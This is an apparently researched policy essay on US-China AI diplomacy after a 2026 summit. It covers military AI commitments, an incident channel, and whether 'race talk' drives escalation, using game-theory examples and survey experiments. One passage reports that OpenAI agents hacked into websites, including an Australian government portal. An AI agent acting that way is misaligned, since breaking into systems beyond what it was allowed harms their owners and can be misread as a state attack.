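Xi broke with nearly five decades of protocol by greeting Trump at the airport with a hug. When they met the next day, 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should do more to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists no new agreement on AI.

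Trump's account went further. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he said that super intelligence (SI) might be "too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", repeating his line from September but now using the term "SI".

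Bessent told CNBC the same day that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. His words, which Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes at length, contain three different versions of it:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

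Suppose a general orders an attack and sends a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. The first version forbids this, because no human took part in the decision to strike each target. The second allows it only if the strikes do not count as major. The third allows it because a human launched the operation. China and the United States are both building drones and command systems that could be allowed under one version and forbidden under another, and the broadest version would constrain them much more than the narrowest.

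VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi's remark about human control concerns AI in general and does not mention weapons. The White House did not answer a request for comment from Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times. Both governments had put the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons in writing. The understanding Bessent described is wider than that statement but much weaker, because without a written text either government could later deny having agreed to it.

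A vague promise might not last, given both militaries' plans for AI. In late September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before an enemy does. Liao supports the understanding but thinks commanders will rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

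### What existed by early December

Officials discussed AI in New York in September, and the two leaders discussed it in Shenzhen. In October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wall Street News. In November Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round for the 27th and were preparing it within their trade talks. It is not clear whether that round took place.

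A conversation between two presidents at the Shenzhen summit could not complete the work Bessent described, because comparing tests of AI models takes specialists and several days. The White House might still say that the summit met the November deadline. The Korea Times had interpreted the fact sheet's "next exchange" as a reference to that meeting.

The two governments were quicker to publicise their trade meetings than their AI talks. Their new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry announced this the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Farm talks are easier to publicise because both sides can announce a sale of soybeans. Xinhua gave the September discussion of AI one sentence, so a November round could have taken place with little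 publicity.

As far as public statements show, the incident channel was still a plan. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, but neither government announced in Shenzhen that it had opened. A week after the speech, no public statement had specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

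Neither government had publicly defined an "incident" either. The investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure in the same way, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

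For a warning to work, the company would first have to notice what its agents had done and tell the American government. An American official would then have to decide that the event was serious enough to report, and know whom to call. The official in Beijing would have to believe the explanation, although a government that had ordered an attack might give the same one. With an agreed definition, American officials could report an incident routinely instead of debating whether to admit it. Using the channel regularly for minor incidents might make later explanations easier to believe, since Beijing could compare earlier warnings with what its own investigators had found.

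### Why Beijing talks to a rival that wants to win

Chinese scholars most often attribute the talks to a wish for stability. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that meetings between officials and ways of managing crises could prolong the calm between the two presidents. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies argues in the NCAFP collection that contact between officials tends to stop when presidents do not push for it, which would make even a summit that achieves little worth holding.

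In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that rivalry and interdependence coexist, and that countries can cooperate on a few shared dangers without sharing values. He would start with AI and nuclear weapons, and include the other nuclear states. If Chinese officials think as he does, they do not see an American president's stated wish to win as ruling out talks.

Status is another motive. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance treats Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China is a peer. Race talk can also give China this recognition. When Trump said in November that America was first, China second and nobody else close, he was claiming victory, but he was also ranking China far ahead of every other country. Beijing wants the recognition without the exclusive two-power arrangement that might come with it. Sun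 notes that China rejects any framework that divides the world into spheres of influence, which fits Guo's insistence on the United Nations.

China also has trade interests to protect. Su says Beijing's aims in the talks cover trade, technology and Taiwan, and include looser export controls. The officials who negotiate tariffs also discuss AI, so a quarrel over AI could disrupt the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French investment bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" because others in his administration are behind the latest chip controls (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). If she is right, Beijing has good reason to stay friendly with Trump and not challenge his remarks about winning.

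Scholars at Chinese institutes are unlikely to tell foreigners that their government wants time to catch up, but Amanda Hsiao of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, makes that argument in the NCAFP collection. She calls the calm a tactical truce in which each side prepares for the next round, with Washington looking for rare earths outside China and Beijing trying to end its dependence on American technology. Her explanation is compatible with the Chinese ones. If she is right, the talks will last only as long as both sides need the truce.

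### Does Beijing ignore the talk?

One reading is that Chinese officials treat Trump's race talk as domestic politics. The best evidence is how state media reported his November press conference. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted "Whoever wins SI wins" without objection. It also quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who calmly said that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Two months earlier, the same newspaper had called Dario Amodei's essay a "silent AI Cold War", although the essay also combined cooperation on safety with an American lead.

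Race talk alone cannot explain why the newspaper treated Amodei and Trump so differently. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, while Trump said he would still sell China older chips, which may explain part of the difference. But the newspaper also had reason to be polite about a president whom Xi had just embraced. Its calm is therefore better evidence that Beijing wanted good relations with Trump than that Chinese officials didn't believe him.

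Trump's record gives Chinese officials reason to doubt what he says. He talked of possible guardrails in May, ruled out any move in September and announced joint guardrails in November. An official who took the September statement literally would have been proved wrong within two days, when the White House published the agreements. The written commitments moved slowly in one direction while Trump's remarks went back and forth, so an official would have learned more from the fact sheets.

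Talk of winning may have made the agreements easier for Trump to sign. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. Bessent used the same logic when he told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" things. A president who has told voters that America is far ahead can talk to Beijing without looking weak. Warnings that America is about to lose, the other common kind of race talk, would not give a president this leeway, and Trump might lose it if a Chinese model took the lead.

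### Or does it keep agreements thin?

The rival reading is that race talk allows agreements but limits how far they go. Nothing the two governments had announced by December prevented either country from developing AI as fast as it could. No agreement limited what a model may do or required either side to share data or admit inspectors. Trump cited the race as his reason for withholding more. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

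Thornton's essay suggests one way this could happen. She writes that the American government has held back from regulating AI at least partly because of "the race with China". A government without binding rules for its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation. If Beijing proposed that both countries require certain tests before release, Bessent could describe what American companies do voluntarily, but he could not promise that they would keep doing it. Regulation would give American negotiators something to offer, and Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

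But the agreements might have been just as limited without any talk of a race. Both governments want to keep their best models secret, for military as well as commercial reasons. Hsiao points to distrust in both bureaucracies, opposition in Congress to selling China better chips, and Beijing's expectation that Washington will return to tougher policies whatever Trump agrees to. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance calls chips the test of each side's sincerity that is easiest to verify, and Washington tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

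In a rough comparison with the Biden years, the amount of race talk was a poor guide to how much the two governments agreed. Biden's officials talked less about winning, and they managed one round of AI talks and the nuclear statement. Trump's officials agreed on a continuing dialogue and an incident channel, even though the president talked about the race much more loudly. The comparison is unfair to Biden in one respect, because frequent summits give officials deadlines, and Trump and Xi had met three times by November and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in December.

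Chinese officials reacted far more sharply to the chip rule of 16 November than to anything Trump said about winning. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes He Weiwen, a trade specialist in Beijing, who wanted Washington to take concrete steps to undo the damage from the new restrictions but did not ask Trump to stop talking about a race.

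## Whether race talk makes escalation more likely

Race talk could make a conflict more likely even if Chinese officials never publicly object to it, for example by changing how Chinese leaders interpret an accident. Scholars have studied parts of this question with theories of how conflicts begin, experiments on Chinese public opinion, and role-playing games about an AI race.

### Spirals and deterrence

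In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how conflicts begin. In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival that mainly wants to be safe. The rival arms out of fear, and the first state takes the new weapons as proof of hostility. Many historians see something like this in Europe before 1914. In the deterrence model, the rival wants gains at other countries' expense, and restraint encourages it to try for more, as British and French concessions encouraged Hitler in the 1930s.

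The models lead to opposite advice. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard prescription for a "greedy" state is to deter it by building up military advantages, communicating resolve and adopting policies that weaken it. Those steps give an insecure state more to fear.

Race talk is a poor deterrent even if China is greedy. A deterrent threat specifies what a rival must not do and the penalty for doing it. "Whoever wins AI, wins" does not specify anything Beijing could do to avoid a penalty. American military strength may still deter China, but race talk adds little to that deterrence.

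People may prefer the deterrence model before they have thought much about it. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people favour standing firm and hitting back when they rely on intuition, and tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure and an analysis of texts by American officials from the Cold War. The deterrence model may still be right about a particular rival. But if the finding also holds in Beijing, officials on both sides would probably turn to that model first in a fast-moving crisis.

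### China's choice in numbers

A small example shows when American talk of a race could change what China does. Suppose each country can either restrain its AI programme or race. The table gives China's payoffs, with higher numbers being better. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| China's choice | United States restrains itself | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
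| Racing | 3 | 2 |

China does best if both countries hold back and worst if it holds back alone. Let *p* be the probability Chinese leaders assign to the United States holding back. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* to China, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3. In this case, China will race unless it is fairly confident that the United States will hold back. This is an assurance game, like the one behind the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

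Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to China instead of 3, because its leaders want to dominate. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any value of *p*. China races even if it is certain of American restraint, so American talk doesn't affect its choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the deterrence model's description of a greedy state.

With the original payoffs, race talk can affect China's choice by lowering *p*. Suppose Chinese leaders start with a *p* of 0.75, so that out of 1,000 possible American governments, they expect 750 to restrain themselves and 250 to race. Suppose also that 80 percent of the restrained governments and 90 percent of the racing ones talk about a race. Then 825 governments talk about a race, and 600 of them are restrained. After hearing race talk, Chinese leaders should put the chance of restraint at 600 out of 825, or 0.73.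 This is still above the 2/3 threshold, so China continues to restrain itself.

Chip controls are stronger evidence than talk. If 30 percent of restrained American governments and 90 percent of racing ones would impose them, then 225 of 750 restrained governments and 225 of 250 racing ones would do so. Once controls are imposed, the chance that the American government is restrained falls to 0.50, and in this example China races.

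Nobody has measured the real percentages, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend on their exact values. Race talk carries little information as long as almost every American politician has a reason to use it. With these numbers, one speech changes China's decision only if *p* starts between 0.67 and 0.69, while controls change it if *p* starts anywhere between 0.67 and 0.86. Four speeches would be enough to push *p* from 0.75 to below 2/3 if Chinese leaders treated each one as fresh evidence. They probably shouldn't, because a politician who has talked about winning once will usually do it again.

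Silence would be more informative than talk, because 150 restrained governments but only 25 racing ones would say nothing about a race. An American government that kept quiet would therefore raise *p* to 0.86. But this effect would not last if Washington noticed it, because a racing government can keep quiet too.

The example also treats words and controls separately, although Chinese readers often encounter them together. Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead three weeks before the 2022 chip controls. If only 10 percent of restrained governments would impose controls and also announce such an aim, compared with 60 percent of racing ones, *p* falls to 0.33, compared with 0.50 for controls without the announcement. A speech that explains an action can therefore lower *p* much more than a speech alone.

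### Rebuilding trust in the laboratory

Offensive realists, who think states must always prepare for the worst, would say that Beijing acts as if *p* were close to zero whatever Washington does. The political scientist Andrew Kydd disagrees. In his model, two states first decide whether to cooperate on something small, then on something larger. The small step must matter enough that a hostile state would rather cheat, but not so much that a frightened state won't risk it. Kydd showed that rational states can always find such a step, however little they trust each other at the start.

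Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this model in a laboratory experiment. As Kydd predicted, players who wanted to cooperate recognised each other best when the small step had intermediate stakes. However, they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. If governments behave the same way, anything that lowers trust does lasting harm, because even a well-chosen gesture repairs only part of it. But the players could not talk to each other, so the experiment shows how people respond to costly signals, not to speeches.

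Leaders also rarely judge a rival on their own. In a large experiment, Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they got new information. First impressions may therefore matter more than the example suggests, which could give race talk extra weight because it often comes before the action, as Sullivan's speech did.

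### Faster armed forces and mistaken attacks

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues made the fullest recent argument that racing is dangerous. They see three dangers for the United States: China could overtake it, the race could trigger a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

They think a race would push both countries to put AI into their armed forces faster, perhaps even into nuclear command. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. They suspect such automation would appeal most to a weaker nuclear state that is losing ground. AI that falls short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp intuitively, and an enemy might manipulate it. Race talk can add to the pressure to move quickly, as when the Chinese military writers in the Lancaster study cited American plans to argue for urgency.

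A war could also begin with a mistake. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that governments may struggle to tell an AI system's failure from a deliberate attack. Suppose an American program that searches for software flaws accidentally shuts down the computers of a Chinese port. An official who has heard for years that America wants unchallenged dominance might suspect an attack rather than a bug, and would have little time to decide. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 report from Tsinghua University, singles out cyber incidents as easy to misread in this way.

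Race talk could probably most plausibly contribute to a conflict by making hostile explanations for accidents come to mind first. This does not require anyone to believe a particular speech. Psychologists call the tendency to see accidents as deliberate "intentionality bias". Kertzer and colleagues tested it and other biases that favour conflict in three large experiments. They found that groups were as prone to these biases as individuals, so meetings of advisers may not correct the error.

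Xiao gives no example of an AI failure that either government has mistaken for an attack. Suspicion between the two countries has many other sources, including Taiwan and decades of spying, and would remain if Americans stopped talking about a race. Xiao's remedies are practical, such as joint exercises on system failures and agreed terminology. The incident channel could help because it is practical too.

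### Fear of a sudden shift in power

States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked while they still could. Rendall and colleagues think AI could create this fear unusually fast. If AI began to improve itself, a country might quickly fall far behind, and it could not easily check how far because tests of AI's abilities are imprecise. Both governments might think they would win a war, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computers. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

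They give several reasons why a government might not attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that appears harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

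Race talk matters more here than it does in the worked example. Leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction will not go to war over it, but American speeches and essays might persuade them that it is real and decisive. Such talk changes China's payoffs as well as its opinion of the United States. If Chinese leaders decide that holding back alone would mean permanent subjection, they might value it at −6 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if *p* is above 8/9. With *p* at 0.75, China would start racing even though its view of American intentions had not changed.

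Warnings about AI's dangers have the opposite effect. Suppose Chinese leaders come to fear losing control of AI, and this lowers the value they place on racing alone from 3 to 2 and on both sides racing from 2 to 1. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/3. Many American essays claim both that AI will be decisive and that it is dangerous, so their overall effect is hard to predict. In public, at least, Chinese leaders have talked more about the danger than about the promise of dominance.

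Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. They offer little evidence for this prediction, and the Chinese government still showed little sign of feeling that pressure by late 2026. They argue more convincingly that in a race each side would have less time for safety research and more reason for secrecy, and would be more willing to gamble. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

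They also criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim, which resembles Dario Amodei's, that a large American lead would leave room for safety. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States was building superintelligence. If fear of a decisive lead can cause a war, the lead is dangerous even if the leading country means to use it carefully. This objection applies less to the lead of months that Amodei describes than to the lasting advantage that Aschenbrenner describes.

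### Provocation and the Chinese public

Race talk could also increase domestic pressure on China's leaders. If the public thinks a foreign government has threatened or humiliated China, leaders who do nothing may lose support. The best evidence on this comes from territorial disputes.

*Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss 2016) describes two national survey experiments that Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran on Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. Some respondents read a reminder that American B-52 bombers had flown through China's air zone in the East China Sea and that the United States had defied Chinese warnings against reconnaissance flights. The reminder increased disapproval of the Chinese government. American warships also patrolled the South China Sea on 27 October and 30 January, while the survey was running, and public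 approval dipped after each patrol.

*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later article on this research, concludes that such incidents put pressure on the government to respond or face disapproval. It finds this pressure even when leaders exaggerate a provocation or recall an old one. Beijing therefore takes a risk when it calls something a provocation. Calm coverage, like the *Global Times* report on Trump's November press conference, gives readers little reason to demand a response.

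Chinese leaders can often satisfy the public with words. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two further experiments in which people disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that leaders did not carry out. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and also found substantial disapproval of empty threats, which came mainly from concern about China's international reputation. On this evidence, a spokesperson risks little by accusing Washington of hegemony, but a ministry risks more if it promises specific countermeasures over a chip rule and then does nothing.

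The government can also retreat from a crisis. In a 2015 experiment in China, Quek and Johnston presented a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested ways for leaders to back down without losing approval. *Can China Back Down?* reports that leaders might calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation or citing the costs of conflict to China's development.

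Beijing's behaviour after the patrols fits these findings. Chubb's *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?* describes a restrained official reaction to the October patrol despite nationalist anger online. According to Majalla's *China's Self-Defeating Nationalism*, the government lost some support by showing restraint, but limited the loss by issuing denunciations and claiming to have driven the Americans away. The Atlantic Council thinks Xi Jinping is unlikely to act aggressively just to please the public, although lower officials are more exposed to criticism from their peers.

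A speech about AI is much less provocative than a warship near islands that China claims. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, finds that Chinese internet users are visibly angry when foreigners criticise China's values, but unlikely to change their views on relations with the United States. If race talk works in a similar way, it might cause a short burst of anger on social media and little else. Race talk is therefore unlikely to lead to war through public pressure, unless Beijing chooses to make an issue of it.

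### Suspicion that is hard to reduce

Other experiments have tested whether ordinary people think in ways that produce a security dilemma. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran a survey experiment in China and the United States and found such thinking in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's point of view changed their policy preferences, often towards escalation.

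Abbe (2026), in an American military study, warns that trying to take China's perspective can amplify conflict. For example, an American who imagines how Beijing sees the chip controls might conclude that Beijing is about to retaliate, and want to act first. Americans tend to project their own thinking onto the Chinese, while Chinese observers tend to assume hostility.

For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), Bell and Quek ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded people of four things that scholars expect to reduce fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and how each side's actions frighten the other. None easily reduced people's sense of threat.

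If suspicion is this hard to change, Americans would probably not gain much Chinese trust just by dropping the word "race". But another speech about a race may not make people who already expect hostility much more suspicious either.

Some evidence also supports deterrence. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports that Western military action in response to the invasion reduced Chinese support for an outright invasion of Taiwan, but had a negligible effect on support for milder military pressure on the island. Western economic measures did little to offset the effect of Russia's invasion. Western firmness evidently does not always anger the Chinese public. But the firmness that reduced support for an invasion was military action, so the study is not evidence that tough talk deters.

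### Support for military AI in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on military AI that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China. Respondents rated six uses, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

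The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of that belief went with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more. People who worried more about AI's risks also supported military AI slightly more, by 0.10 points, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

A security dilemma might explain this last result. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and expects other countries to build military versions may conclude that their own country needs them too. Alternatively, people who see large risks may simply think AI is important. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

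If race talk built public support for Chinese military AI by making America look threatening, Chinese people who distrusted the United States should have supported military AI more. The researchers report links between distrust of Russia and support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but no similar link in China with distrust of the United States. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because the measure of distrust was a single question about whether the United States behaves responsibly in the world.

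Autonomous systems that kill without human involvement were the least popular use in all nine countries, but average support for them fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain. Even so, Chinese and American public opinion seems unlikely to stop the two governments from writing down the understanding on human control that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen.

### Forty-three games

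In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players act out a hypothetical AI race as the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft or Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three senior facilitators' recollections of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

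The games often ended with the players in two blocs, American and Chinese. The losing side then often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, much as Rendall and colleagues fear. Teams also often reached transformative AI at the same time, so nobody had the lasting lead that made racing seem worthwhile. Spying was widespread, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Cutting off chip supplies slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the game less stable.

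Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. Over the years, the facilitators grew more worried about direct military conflict. They also came to think that agreements should guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments, so that neither side has to fear destruction if it comes second. American talk of unchallenged dominance does not give China that guarantee.

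The games suggest how a race could go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how likely that is. Players know that nobody will die, and a game that lasts an evening rewards dramatic moves. The designers also built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the results come from facilitators' memories. Most importantly, the players start in a race, so the games cannot show whether race talk would have started one.

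### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments, surveys or games tested how Chinese people respond to American talk of an AI race. The experiments on provocation used military incidents and threats over territory. Respondents in the nine-country survey answered questions about military AI but did not see an American speech. None of the Chinese evidence comes from the officials who decide on AI policy or military action. Expressing disapproval in a survey is also very different from deciding to escalate.

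Researchers could test part of the question fairly easily. They could show some Chinese respondents an American speech about winning the AI race, some a report of new chip controls, some both and some neither, then ask whether China should accept limits on AI. Comparing the four groups would show whether the speech changes answers by itself, only alongside controls, or not at all. The results might tell us something about leaders too. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that scholars exaggerate the differences between the two groups. But the survey would measure reactions to a single speech, whereas leaders have been reading such speeches for years.

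### The case for capabilities and controls

A sceptic can argue that Chinese leaders respond to America's capabilities and its actions towards China, and would have behaved much the same if American officials had never used the word "race". A government that plans for the next decade cannot rely on a president's words, friendly or hostile, because the next president may say something else, while America's chips, data centres and AI models will still be there after an election.

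The record since 2014 fits this argument well. AlphaGo, ChatGPT and Mythos each prompted a response from Chinese officers or officials, and the 2022 controls pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Comparable changes in Chinese policy after a speech are hard to find. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped American forces select targets in Iran in 2026. Chinese military planners would have studied this no matter what Washington called its AI policy.

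Americans have described AI as a contest with China in almost every year since 2017, while Chinese policy has changed several times. Such constant talk cannot explain why policy changed in a particular month, though it could still affect how people interpret everything else they hear.

Supporters of the spiral model can reply that race talk helped produce the controls, which is probably true of some of them. But in that case the talk did harm by influencing policy in Washington, so American officials would gain little by speaking more softly to Beijing while keeping the same policies.

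The closest thing to a test came between July 2025 and the summer of 2026. The White House published "Winning the Race" and race talk grew louder, while Washington approved sales to China of the H20 chip and then the better H200. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the American government was not consistently racing. If words mattered most, relations on AI should have worsened, but the two governments agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue. The trade truce and the presidents' wish for successful summits may explain much of this. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 also suggests that looser controls did not restore its trust.
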